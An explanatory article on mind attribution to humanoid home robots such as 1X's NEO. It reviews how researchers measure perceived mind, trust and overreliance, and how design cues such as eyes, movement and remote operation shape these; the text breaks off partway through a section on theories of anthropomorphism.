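# Mind Attribution to Humanoid Home Robots and Overreliance on Embodied AI Assistants

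## Humanoid home robots and the worry about overreliance

A humanoid home robot is a machine with a roughly human body (a head, a trunk, two arms and usually two legs) that a company sells or rents for work in private households. Some of these robots use a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to let their owners give orders, ask questions and chat aloud. An embodied AI assistant is a machine that talks with its user and acts through a physical body. A conversational assistant works through text or voice and has no body.

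People readily see thoughts, intentions and feelings in things that look or act human. This habit could do harm with a household robot, because someone who sees a mind in it may trust it more than its abilities warrant, tell it things they would never tell an appliance, and follow its advice even when it is wrong. Researchers call that last error overreliance. How much overreliance matters depends partly on what the robots can do, and at the end of 2026 they can do less than their advertising suggests.

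### NEO and the market for home humanoids

The best-known example is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, which opened orders on 28 October 2025. In the announcement, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich's *NEO Home Robot* (2025), the company set the price at $20,000 for early delivery, or $499 a month for customers willing to wait longer. A deposit of $200 reserves a robot, and the monthly plan runs for at least six months, according to IBTimes UK's *How Much is NEO Robot?*

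NEO stands 5 feet 6 inches (168 cm) tall and weighs 66 pounds (30 kg). A soft polymer lattice covers its hardware under a washable knit suit. Motors move the limbs by pulling on artificial tendons, which keeps the movements gentle. Merritt (2026), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, reported that the robot moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge. NEO resembles a person partly for engineering reasons. According to Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, its hands are humanlike because a household robot has to work in rooms made for people. Other features have more to do with manner. On its product page, *NEO*, 1X advertises "Emotive Ear Rings", which signal things like battery level and attention, and software that responds to gestures and facial expressions. The page lists conversation under "Companion",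 together with jokes, stories and games.

The robot uses a built-in language model to converse. According to Jang and colleagues, the software detects when someone is addressing the robot, uses camera images in its replies (it can suggest a dish from the ingredients on the counter) and stores earlier conversations. Owners can have it set reminders, schedule appointments and keep grocery lists. 1X says they can also ask it about history, for recipes and for advice.

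1X states that NEO "works autonomously by default", and that owners can book a "1X Expert" for chores the software cannot yet do. The expert, a company employee, guides the robot remotely, and the session supplies training data for the software. 1X promised modest tasks from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching objects and switching off lights.

Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in a Russian technology magazine, recounts a day that Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* spent with NEO. The robot put forks in the dishwasher, wiped a table, folded a sweater and took water from the fridge, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled all of these actions. In a separate trial by the hosts of the podcast *Hard Fork*, the robot could not pick an object up from the floor and had trouble keeping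 its balance. The hardware has since improved. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described new hands with touch sensors and force control, but found that robots still could not do everyday chores reliably on their own.

1X is open about its use of operators. Компьютерра reports that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said operators will do much of the early work, and that the first buyers must agree to let an employee see them and their home through the cameras. The operator connects only at an agreed time and with the owner's permission. The Robot Report adds that owners can put parts of the home off limits and have the system blur people's faces, and IBTimes UK mentions ear lights that change during remote operation.

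Remote operation complicates the attribution of a mind to the robot. During an expert session, a person is controlling it, so an owner who feels that somebody in there understands the kitchen is correct. An hour later, the same robot can be running on software alone. An owner who has watched it load a dishwasher neatly under remote control has learned something about the operator's skill and very little about the software's, but could easily attribute the operator's skill to the robot.

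Reports conflict on whether any customer has a NEO at home. According to the title of the Компьютерра article from 25 October 2026, humanoids have finally arrived in people's flats, but the text describes only preorders and planned deliveries. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, reported 10,000 bookings in the first five days, promised that the first robots would ship in 2026, and told some buyers to expect theirs later. The robots then leaving the company's factory in Hayward, California, were going first to its own staff, who would test them in homes. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* put the first private deliveries at the end of the year. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". No confirmed delivery to a paying customer appears to have followed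 by early December, so NEO is best described as a product on order, with some units already with employees.

Koetsier also describes a video of a NEO head, a factory reject with no body, that 1X's chief designer had put on top of some books. When someone asked it to choose a film, it started *The Lord of the Rings* on the television. Koetsier suggests that the head may prove at least as useful as the hands and feet, since laundry is much harder for robots than answering questions. If so, the most capable part of a home humanoid is the voice assistant it shares with smart speakers, which is also the part that gives advice.

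Humanoid robots already clean some customers' homes by the hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, from August 2026, covers a pilot in San Francisco in which the company Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour and accepts up to 1,000 households. The robots wear black company uniforms and have names such as Chelsea and Elon. A woman who tried the service was satisfied with the work, but De La Cruz (2026), in *Present-Day Developments*, reported that a person was controlling the robot remotely. Experts told CBS News that wider adoption would take years. HumanoidMegaHub, a website that follows the industry, cites a count by Counterpoint Research of more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, with most of the increase coming from theme parks, shops and public venues rather than homes.

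Almost nobody has yet lived for months with an autonomous humanoid. The evidence on overreliance comes from laboratory studies, online experiments and research on other kinds of machine, so applying it to humanoids in the home means extrapolating.

### Terms

Much of the confusion in this field comes from terms with similar meanings. Human-likeness is a property of the machine, while anthropomorphism is a person's act of attributing human traits to it. Trust also differs from reliance because it is an attitude rather than a behaviour.

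| Term | Meaning | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | Observable features of a machine, such as a face, a voice or gestures, that resemble a person's | The robot's head turns towards whoever is speaking |
| Anthropomorphism | A person's attribution of human characteristics to something that is not human | The owner calls the robot "he" and finds him polite |
| Mind attribution | The part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental capacities: judging that a machine can think, intend or feel | The owner believes the robot wants the kitchen to be tidy |
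| Trust | The expectation that a machine will do well by the user in a situation with some risk | The owner expects the robot to carry the good glasses safely |
| Self-disclosure | Telling another party personal information | The owner tells the robot about a quarrel with a daughter |
| Reliance | Acting on a machine's advice or leaving a task to it | The owner lets the robot carry the glasses |
| Overreliance | Following or delegating to a machine where it is wrong or not able enough | The owner lets it carry the glasses although its grip often slips |

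Mind attribution itself has two dimensions, according to *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). In an online survey, people compared thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, an adult, a dog, a frog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, a robot head with large eyes and movable ears. For each pair, respondents judged which character had more of a given mental capacity. The survey covered eighteen capacities, from hunger to planning. Agency and experience accounted for nearly all the variation in the answers. Agency was the perceived capacity to plan, remember, communicate and exercise self-control. Experience was the perceived capacity to feel, which included pain, fear, pleasure and consciousness.

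Respondents gave God a great deal of agency and little experience, and gave the baby the reverse. Kismet received some agency and almost no experience. Respondents held characters with more agency more responsible for wrongdoing, and were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience. Kismet was a single robot that respondents knew only from a short description and a picture, so its ratings are weak evidence of how people would see a robot that talks to them at home every day. The distinction between agency and experience still applies to home robots, since an owner can credit a robot with a good memory and still be certain that it feels nothing when it falls.

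Older research suggests that people may treat machines socially without attributing a mind to them. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) had experienced computer users complete a tutoring session on a computer and then rate its performance. Participants rated the computer more favourably when they entered their ratings on it than when they used a different one, much as people soften criticism when they deliver it face to face. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, a review of this work, Nass and Moon (2000) noted that participants consistently denied that anyone should treat a computer this way. They argued that a few social cues, such as language and turn-taking, trigger social rules that people follow out of lifelong habit, even if they don't believe the machine has a mind.

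### The supposed chain

The worry about humanoid robots joins these ideas into a causal hypothesis with four links:

1. Humanlike cues raise mind attribution.
2. Mind attribution raises trust.
3. Trust raises self-disclosure.
4. Trust raises reliance, including reliance on wrong advice.

Suppose a 78-year-old woman takes one blood-pressure tablet every morning from a box with a compartment for each day. At eleven o'clock she cannot remember whether she has taken it, so she asks the robot, which tells her that she took it at breakfast. But the tablet is still in the box. The robot's cameras recorded her opening the lid, and its software classified this as taking the tablet. The case is invented, but the robot would need only spoken answers, camera images and a stored memory, which are the kinds of function that 1X advertises.

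Under the hypothesis, when the robot turns its head to her and answers in a friendly voice, she gets the impression that it noticed her at breakfast and remembers, as a relative would. She therefore expects the answer to be right, leaves the box shut and misses her dose. She may also tell the robot that her memory has been getting worse, which gives a company's product information about her health.

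Any of the links can fail on its own. The first fails if she likes the face but still regards the robot as an appliance with a camera. The second depends on which kind of mind she sees. If she credits the robot with attention and memory, she has a reason to believe its answer. If she thinks it is fond of her, she has a reason to be kind to it, but no reason to think its software can tell an open lid from a swallowed tablet. Perceived intention might even lower her trust, because a robot with intentions could mean to deceive her.

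She could trust the robot with her pills but not tell it about her family, particularly if she knows that an employee sometimes watches through its cameras. She could also talk freely because she thinks nobody is there to judge her, which is the opposite of the reason given in the hypothesis. Her reliance on the robot may also differ from her opinion of it. She may say she trusts it completely and still look in the pill box, because that takes five seconds. Or she may not think highly of it but skip the tablet without checking, because the box is upstairs.

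Even if every step in the chain holds, human-likeness may raise reliance only slightly through it. In a simple linear model, the effect of the first variable on the last through the chain is the product of the effects at each step. To use invented but not unusual values, if a one-unit rise in human-likeness raises mind attribution by 0.4 units, each unit of mind attribution raises trust by 0.3, and each unit of trust raises reliance by 0.3, then reliance rises by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.036 units, which few experiments could detect. Human-likeness could also affect reliance by another route. If Nass and Moon are right about habit, a humanlike voice could make the woman reluctant to contradict the robot even if she never supposes that it thinks. Finding that people rely more on a more humanlike machine therefore does not show that mind attribution is the reason.

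In the pill case, she over-relies on the robot when she skips her tablet because it wrongly tells her she has already taken it. If the robot had been right, skipping the tablet would have been appropriate reliance. The remedy is to follow the robot when it is right and check when it may be wrong, since distrusting it every time could lead her to take a double dose. This is hard for someone who cannot tell from the robot's voice whether an answer is right.

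The definition also covers delegating to a machine that is "not able enough", even when a particular answer is correct. If the software mistakes an open lid for a swallowed pill about once a week, a person who leaves all the tracking to it is overrelying on it every day, including the days when it is right. Experiments on faulty robots mostly study reliance on a single wrong answer, because a researcher can plant an error and count who follows it. In households, ongoing overreliance may well be more common, and it is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong on most days.

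## How mind attribution and overreliance are measured

To test whether humanlike cues lead to overreliance, researchers need to measure how much mind a person attributes to a robot and how much that person relies on it. There is no standard instrument for either. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022) reviewed the research on mind attribution in *Mental State Attribution to Robots* and found considerable diversity in terms and methods. Two studies of "mind perception" may therefore have measured different things.

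### Ratings of mental capacities

Gray and colleagues had respondents compare characters in pairs. Robot researchers more often have participants rate a single robot on a list of capacities. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (2024), participants read statements about a robot, such as "George can experience fear", and marked their agreement from 1 to 7. Researchers usually combine such ratings into separate scores for agency and experience.

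This works only if the capacities fall into the same two groups each time, and they don't always. The answers about George formed three groups, with morality and the understanding of emotion in a group of their own, and the researchers had to force the analysis to produce two. In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, two groups did emerge, but morality fell under experience, while Gray and colleagues had found it under agency. Consciousness moved from experience to agency, though narrowly. A robot's "agency" score can therefore include consciousness in one study but not in another.

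Other questionnaires divide the mind into more categories. In *Can empathy affect the attribution of mental states to robots?* (2023), people who had met the small humanoid NAO answered 25 questions about its knowledge, emotions, desires, imagination and senses. Each answer was "a lot", "a little" or "not at all", giving up to 10 points per category and 50 in total. The same total can hide different views of the robot. A robot scores 20 if it gets full marks for knowledge and senses and nothing for the rest, or if it gets 4 in every category, but only in the second case does the respondent attribute any emotion to it.

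Some of these answers may also simply describe the hardware. A robot with cameras and microphones can literally watch and listen, so an owner who ticks "a lot" for both is not necessarily attributing a mind to it. Questions about hunger have the opposite problem, because hardly anyone will say a machine feels hungry, even if it seems alive to them in some other way. Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, avoided such questions by using scales that run between two opposite descriptions. They still found two dimensions, which they called "emotion" and "intelligence" and matched to experience and agency.

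### Asking whether the robot has a mind

Researchers can also ask people directly whether a robot has a mind, yes or no. Koban and Banks (2023) examined how the answer relates to ratings of individual mental capacities in *It feels, therefore it is*. They reanalysed six earlier studies with 967 participants in total, all of whom had seen the same humanoid, Ray, on video or in person. Ray had a woman's voice and, in most cases, a humanlike face. A hidden operator controlled it using a fixed set of responses. Depending on the study, participants saw Ray take psychological tests, chat, play, or behave in morally good, bad or doubtful ways.

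Participants rated Ray from 1 to 7 on twenty capacities in three groups. Affective capacity covered feelings, such as happiness. Reality-interaction capacity covered basic abilities, such as perceiving, remembering and moving independently. Social-moral capacity included telling right from wrong. Participants also said whether they thought Ray had a mind.

About half of the participants said yes, attributing a mind to Ray. The published table adds up to 516 yes answers (53%), but it appears to have the first study's counts reversed. It lists 88 yes and 37 no, while the regression for that study fits 37 yes and 88 no. Switching those counts gives a total of 465 (48%). Either figure is far from the uniform denial that Nass and Moon described in 2000. Yet the average rating for affective capacity was below the midpoint of the scale in all six studies, so participants on the whole doubted that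 Ray could feel.

Koban and Banks then calculated how much each extra point on one rating changed the odds of a yes, holding the other two ratings constant. An extra point of affective capacity multiplied the odds by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 64%. An extra point of reality-interaction capacity multiplied the odds by 1.40, which would raise a 50% chance to 58%, but this link was statistically significant in only one of the six studies when each was analyzed separately. Social-moral capacity made no clear difference (odds multiplied by 1.08).

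If this holds for other robots, asking people whether a robot has a mind, yes or no, is a poor way to study reliance. The woman with the pill box trusts the robot's attention and memory, which are reality-interaction capacities, but her answer would depend more on whether she thinks it has feelings.

Koban and Banks call their findings exploratory because the six studies used one robot and had other purposes. They also note that the same people gave both the ratings and the yes/no answer after the same encounter. Someone might sense feeling in Ray and conclude that it has a mind, or decide at once that it has a mind and then raise the emotion ratings to match.

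### The tendency to anthropomorphise in general

Researchers usually measure how readily a person attributes minds to nonhuman things with the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ), which Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley introduced in *Who Sees Human?* (2010). According to *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory-of-mind in brain and behaviour*, respondents rate animals, natural things and devices from 0 to 10 on fifteen questions such as "to what extent does the average robot have consciousness?" Fifteen more questions, such as one about how lethargic the average camera is, control for people who give high ratings to anything.

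The IDAQ measures a person's general tendency to anthropomorphize, not their view of a particular robot. This is useful in research on reliance because respondents can complete it before they meet the robot, so the robot's performance cannot influence their answers. But someone who attributes intentions to a dog or the sea may not attribute them to a machine such as a dishwasher. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025) therefore uses a version of the questionnaire adapted to cover only robots.

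Waytz and colleagues reported that IDAQ scores predict how much trust people place in an agent, but such predictions can be weak. In *“Cute Companion” or “Awful Thing”* (2026), a study of robot pets, the scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in how alive the robots seemed and about 4% in how receptive people were to robot companions. Both results were statistically significant, but a manufacturer could predict very little about a customer's response to the robot from their score.

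### Explaining a robot by its beliefs and desires

Another approach is to show people a robot doing something and see how they explain it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. A driver taking the design stance expects the car to slow down because its makers gave it brakes. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts its behavior from the beliefs and desires it ought to have.

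Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, tested whether people explain a robot's behaviour mechanically or by mental states. They made 34 short photo stories about the humanoid robot iCub, each with two captions. One caption explained iCub's behaviour mechanically, for example by calibration, and the other by a mental state such as curiosity. Participants moved a slider from the middle towards the caption they found more plausible, with 0 for fully mechanical and 100 for fully mental.

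The 106 Italian speakers averaged 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. Scores for individual stories ranged from 10 to 78. Marchesi and colleagues stressed that the average differed significantly from zero, but this is easy to achieve when the slider starts at 50 and cannot go below zero. The variation between people is more informative. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 27 leaned towards mental explanations overall and 62 towards mechanical ones.

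Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the same stories to 353 French speakers and cut the test to the twelve most consistent items. These fell into two groups, with stories that showed iCub with a person averaging 51 and stories that showed it alone averaging 31. The original study had found no such grouping, although eight of its nine stories with averages above 50 also showed a person with the robot. A household robot spends much of its time around people, so tests that show a robot alone may understate how readily its owners would explain its behavior in mental terms. Scores on the short test correlated between 0.26 and 0.44 with ratings of iCub's agency, sociability and liveliness, which suggests that the measures are related but not interchangeable.

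Explaining a robot's behaviour in mental terms doesn't show that a person believes it has a mind. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledged that people may only treat a robot as if it had mental states. If the woman with the pill box tells her daughter, "It thinks I've taken my tablet," she may mean this literally, or she may be using shorthand for what the software has recorded, as people do when they say that the satnav thinks they are on the motorway. With a grandchild in the room, she could be playing along with a story in which the robot is a member of the family. Or she may have no opinion about the robot's mind and find that she can predict its next reminder by supposing it has beliefs.

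Mind attribution occurs only in the literal case. In the other cases, the speaker describes or predicts the robot's behaviour in mental terms without believing that it has those mental states. People can say things they don't mean literally, but it is hard to see how they could believe something non-literally. Neither the slider test nor a recording of what owners say to their robots can distinguish these cases without further questions about what the speaker believes.

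The difference matters for reliance because someone who suspects the robot is wrong would also say "it thinks I've taken my tablet." A researcher who counted the remark as a sign of mind attribution, and expected the speaker to follow the robot, would have misread her.

### Measuring trust and reliance

Most studies of trust use questionnaires. Participants agree or disagree with statements such as "I can depend on this robot", often with separate items for whether the robot is competent and whether it is honest or well-meaning. Questionnaires are quick and suit the definition of trust as an attitude. But participants risk nothing by agreeing, and they may rate a robot generously if they have just spent a pleasant ten minutes with it.

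In a trust game, a participant receives money, say $10, and decides how much of it to send to the robot. The experimenter triples that amount, and the robot then returns some of the money or keeps it all. In principle, sending more shows more trust, and researchers have used such a game to compare ten countries. But the amount also depends on how much the participant enjoys gambling and whether she thinks a robot has any use for money. Trusting a robot to return money is also different from trusting it to be accurate about medication.

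Measures of advice-taking are closer to household use. The participant gives an answer, receives the machine's answer, and can then switch. In *Mind in the Machine* (2018), participants chose between two items, a robot made suggestions, and the researchers counted how many decisions participants changed over seven critical trials. Some choices were matters of taste and others had an objective answer. Participants rated the robot's agency and experience afterwards, so being persuaded may have affected their ratings. An experiment with ChatGPT also measured advice-taking.

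Researchers also count how many people comply when a robot asks them to do something, such as continue a dull task. This measures actual behaviour, but the reason for it is often unclear. Participants may comply because they trust the robot, because refusing feels rude, or because they assume the experimenter wants them to.

### Calculating overreliance

None of these counts amounts to overreliance until the researcher knows whether the machine was right. Overreliance is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and underreliance is the share of right advice that the person rejects:

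- Overreliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice
- Underreliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

In an invented example, a robot gives advice on 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether today's tablet is still in the box. It is right 80 times and wrong 20 times. User A follows 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, while User B follows 95% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. A user who rejects the robot's answer gives the opposite one, which is correct when the robot is wrong and a mistake when it is right.

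| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (correct) | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (mistake) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed (mistake) | 6 | 14 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct) | 14 | 6 |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 30% | 70% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 86 | 82 |

Both users do better than the robot, which would have scored 80 on its own. B follows it more often overall (90 times, against 78 for A) and makes four more mistakes. A study that reported only how often people followed the robot would show that B relied on it more, but not that this led to more mistakes.

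A's lead depends on how often users find the correct answer after rejecting wrong advice. When a question has several possible answers, such as which tablet to take, knowing that the robot is wrong doesn't tell the user what is right. If both users then choose correctly only half the time, A gets 72 + 7 = 79 decisions right and B gets 76 + 3 = 79. Both would have done slightly better by always obeying the robot.

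The comparison also depends on the robot's accuracy. With yes-or-no decisions and the same habits, B makes more correct decisions than A once the robot is right more than about 89% of the time, because B rejects less good advice. A high rate of overreliance therefore need not mean worse decisions overall, although it may still be dangerous if the robot's rare mistakes are serious.

An experiment with a single planted error cannot measure underreliance, so it cannot distinguish people who spot bad advice from people who ignore the robot altogether. Researchers also need to know what participants would have done without the robot. If it wrongly tells someone that she has taken her pill, and she already believed she had, she may act on the advice without relying on it. Researchers therefore ask participants for an answer before giving the advice, or compare them with a group that gets none.

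### What "predictor" can mean

Papers in this field often report that mind attribution "predicts" trust or reliance. In the weakest sense, this means the two are correlated, so people who see more mind in a robot also tend to rely on it more. The IDAQ results and the odds that Koban and Banks calculated are correlational in this sense.

A stronger claim is that mind attribution improves the prediction of reliance even after accounting for how competent people think the robot is. A person who credits a robot with memory and planning probably also expects it to get things right, and that expectation alone could explain the reliance. Haresamudram (2025), in *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens*, a thesis based on video studies of chatbots, voice assistants and robots, concluded that trust depends less on an agent's humanlike traits than on its performance. A researcher can test whether mind attribution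 has an additional effect by entering it and perceived competence into the same regression. The result is easier to interpret for experience than for agency, because perceived agency overlaps so much with perceived competence that holding competence constant may remove part of what the researcher is trying to study.

The strongest meaning is causal, and the worry about home robots requires it. Statisticians would call mind attribution a mediator, a middle step between appearance and reliance. Two linear equations describe it:

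- Mind attribution = constant + *a* × human-likeness
- Reliance = constant + *c* × human-likeness + *b* × mind attribution

Here *a* is the effect of human-likeness on mind attribution, and *b* is the effect of mind attribution on reliance among people who see equally humanlike robots. The indirect effect of human-likeness on reliance, through mind attribution, is *a* × *b*. The remaining effect of human-likeness is *c*.

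Suppose that adding a face raises the average mind rating by 0.8 points, and that each additional rating point leads people to follow 5 percentage points more of the robot's wrong advice. The indirect effect through mind attribution is 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points. If the face raises overreliance by 10 percentage points in total, the other 6 come from effects of the face other than increased mind attribution.

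Researchers can estimate *a* and *b* from a single survey, but they cannot show that these are causal effects, because other explanations fit the same answers. People who have followed a robot's advice and done well may credit it with a mind as a result. Enthusiasm for technology could also raise both mind ratings and reliance, making *b* positive even if changing someone's view of the robot's mind would not change their behaviour.

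Randomly assigning people to a robot with or without a face lets researchers estimate the causal effect of the face on mind attribution (*a*), because the two groups differ only by chance in everything else. It doesn't do the same for the effect of mind attribution on reliance (*b*), because participants' beliefs about the robot's mind aren't randomly assigned. To estimate *b* causally, researchers would have to change those beliefs separately, for instance by describing the same robot in different ways, while keeping its perceived competence the same. This is difficult because a description that makes a robot sound thoughtful usually makes it sound capable as well.

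Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The mind in the machine*, noted that some early experiments had varied a robot's appearance without checking whether people then saw more of a mind in it. Bhatti and Robert (2023), in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, attributed part of the problem to the word "anthropomorphism", which researchers use both for humanlike design and for the user's response to it. They also argued against treating this response as fixed. An owner may tire of treating a robot like a person once the novelty fades, so a rating of its mind taken on the first day may no longer apply when the robot later makes a mistake about the owner's medication.

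## What leads people to see a mind in a robot

Whether someone sees a mind in a robot depends partly on how the robot looks and behaves, and partly on what that person already believes and wants. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, give the example of a robot that moves away when somebody approaches. One person may conclude that it is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. In their framework, the robot's design prompts a first impression, which people revise as they watch what it does. The framework is theoretical, and some parts of it have stronger evidence than others.

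### Eyes and other human features

*The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Hietanen, Linnunsalo and Küster, published in *Consciousness and Cognition*. The researchers used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of full-bodied humanoid robots, showing each robot once with eyes and once without. Each of 200 adults recruited online looked at 24 pictures and rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, the robot's capacity to do things like exercise self-control or experience fear.

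Participants rated the robots with eyes higher on both agency and experience. Eyes made more difference on robots with childlike proportions than on adult-looking ones. Robots with a screen for a face scored slightly higher than those with a physical face, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced computing.

Another 100 adults took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task in which faster responses indicate a stronger mental link between pictures and words. About half sorted pictures of the robots along with words about agency, such as "planful" and "mindless", and the rest with words about experience, such as "sensitive" and "unfeeling". Both groups linked eyes more readily with having a mind. In the press release *Eyes affect our perception of a humanoid robot's mind* (2025), Tampere University, the researchers' institution, took this as a sign that eyes affect mind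 perception at a preconscious level.

The test does not show that participants believed the robots could feel. People are used to seeing fear and affection in the eyes of other people and animals, so they may quickly pair eyes with "sensitive" whatever they think of the robot in the picture. The ratings are closer to considered judgements, but someone who rates two dozen similar robots may notice what varies and guess what the researchers expect. Dolan reports the direction of the effects but not their size. Linnunsalo also cautioned that still pictures cannot show how people would respond to a robot that moves and speaks.

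*Robots with Display Screens* compared a robot with no face on its screen to the same robot showing either a silver face or a more humanlike one. People rated the robot higher on agency and experience when it showed either face, but the difference between the two faces was not statistically significant.

Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese (2016), in *Seeing Minds in Others*, looked for the point at which making a robot look more human starts to affect whether people see a mind in it. They digitally blended a mechanical robot head into a humanoid one, and then the humanoid head into a photograph of a person, in steps of 10%. Online, 160 participants rated each picture from 1 to 7 on five questions, including whether the figure looked alive, had a mind and would feel pain if it fell.

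The mechanical head scored between 1.6 and 2.4 on the five questions, and ratings hardly rose as the picture changed from that head to the humanoid one. They began to rise only when the picture was about 25% human, after which each step added between 0.35 and 0.59 points. In a follow-up with 158 participants and 39 questions, ratings began to rise at about 50% human. Martini and colleagues concluded that people first decide whether something can have a mind, and that human features add to the impression only if they decide it can.

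The evidence for a sharp threshold is weaker than this suggests. In the first experiment, a smooth curve fitted the ratings practically as well as two straight lines with a break between them (74.1 against 73.8 on a measure of fit where lower is better). The two lines fitted much better than the curve in the follow-up (74.3 against 142.0), but Martini and colleagues acknowledged that the break could come from their choice of three source pictures. A blend of two robots contains no part of a real human face, so the flat ratings for those blends may not be surprising.

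They also reported that the threshold was the same for every mental capacity, but the published estimates from the first experiment contradict this. Ratings of being alive began to climb when the picture was about 9% human, while ratings of feeling pain began to climb only at about 37%, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. In the follow-up, the thresholds coincided.

The results for eyes suggest that small differences in how home humanoids look affect how much mind people see in them. If there is a threshold anywhere near 50%, such differences should have little effect, because every home humanoid now on offer is below it. These findings may be compatible if human-likeness is not a single quantity. The change from the mechanical head to the humanoid one mainly added an oval face and a shell over the wiring, and eyes may matter more than a shell. The brain-imaging study *Can Machines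 Think?* also found a steady rise rather than a threshold. The more human features a participant's counterpart had, the more the participant showed brain activity that the researchers associated with thinking about another mind. But this activity does not show whether someone believes that a machine has thoughts.

Appearance may also matter less than what people know a thing to be. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020), in *The Eternal Robot*, asked 481 people to imagine a robot whose parts were replaced one by one with human equivalents, or a human whose parts were replaced with robotic ones. After all twenty replacements, participants still did not rate the former robot as fully human. Some objected that it had been produced unnaturally, and others said it was still a robot. Participants rated humanness rather than mind, but their answers suggest that a robot's origin can outweigh its human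 features.

### Movement, speech and who is in control

People can see intentions in things that don't look human. Martini and colleagues cite a 1944 experiment in which viewers attributed motives to plain geometric shapes because a large triangle seemed to be chasing a small one. In *The influence of eye position on the animacy impression*, Kawabe, Akiyama and Yokosaka (2025) used a robot that was a moving cube with eyes on its top surface. It seemed more alive, and more as if it had intentions, when its eyes were on the side it was moving towards. The effect of a robot's eyes can therefore depend on whether they fit its movements.

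Speech has a similar effect, as do humanlike movements with no obvious cause, according to earlier research cited in *Psychophysiological responses*. In *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent*, participants read eye contact as an attempt to communicate just as readily from robots as from humans. Those robots had eyes built like human ones, while earlier studies that found a difference had used robots with fixed eyes or schematic eyes on a screen.

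People also respond to what they believe is controlling the robot. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, varied both this belief and the robot's appearance. They showed 99 undergraduates a short video in which a robot demonstrated its abilities and chatted with a student about college football. Half saw NAO, a humanoid 58 cm tall, and the others saw PeopleBot, which is about 1.5 metres tall and has cameras and grippers but no human shape. Both robots had the same script and voice. Before the video, an experimenter told about half the participants that the robot acted on its own, and the rest that a person in another room controlled it.

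Crowell and colleagues expected participants to anthropomorphise the humanoid NAO more than PeopleBot, and the autonomous robot more than the remote-controlled one, but neither prediction held. Participants ranked fourteen adjectives by how well they suited the robot, and they placed humanlike traits such as "thoughtful" and "jealous" higher for PeopleBot than for NAO. The researchers suspected that NAO's size made it look like a toy.

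The ranking method could also explain this result. The other seven adjectives described behaviour, such as "agile" and "energetic", and because participants ranked all fourteen together, placing one set higher pushed the other lower. If participants found NAO more agile, "thoughtful" would have dropped down the list even if they found both robots equally thoughtful. On a separate checklist, where participants judged each adjective on its own, appearance made no significant difference to the human traits.

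On the checklist, participants did attribute more human social qualities to the robot, including "rude" as well as "friendly", when they thought a person was operating it. The effect was modest. Crowell and colleagues suggest that participants were describing the operator, or "indirect agent", and saw the robot as a kind of interface.

Children responded differently in *The wizard and I* (2022), an experiment in which 168 participants aged 7 to 10 each met a NAO robot that a person controlled, either openly or in secret. The children who knew about the operator thought the robot less autonomous and anthropomorphised it less. The two groups showed no detectable difference in how alive the robot seemed to them, how close they felt to it or how much they trusted it. The two experiments are compatible if the students were rating the robot and its operator together, while the children were rating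 the robot alone. But the students also differed from the children in age, watched a video instead of meeting a robot, and answered different questions.

It is therefore hard to predict how owners of a robot such as NEO will see it when they know that an employee sometimes takes control. They might see it as more like an appliance, or they might see the operator's personality in it. Neither experiment used a robot that switched between a person and software. A researcher who asks owners whether their robot is considerate would also need to ask whether they are thinking of the robot or the operator.

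If a person secretly operates a robot, its owner has no reason to attribute its behaviour to a human. Laboratory studies often create this situation with the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a robot that participants believe is autonomous. Participants are therefore rating a robot guided by human judgement, and their ratings may overstate how much mind people would see in a robot that runs on software alone.

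### Prediction, company and differences between people

The best-known theory of why people anthropomorphise comes from the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, who published it in 2007. Crowell and colleagues summarise its three factors:

- **Knowledge of humans.** People know humans better than they know machines, and they draw on that knowledge when a thing looks or moves like a person.
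- **The wish to predict.** People want to understand and control their surroundings, and attributing intentions to an unfamiliar thing gives them a way to anticipate it.
- **The wish for company.** People who lack human contact may look for it in objects and animals.

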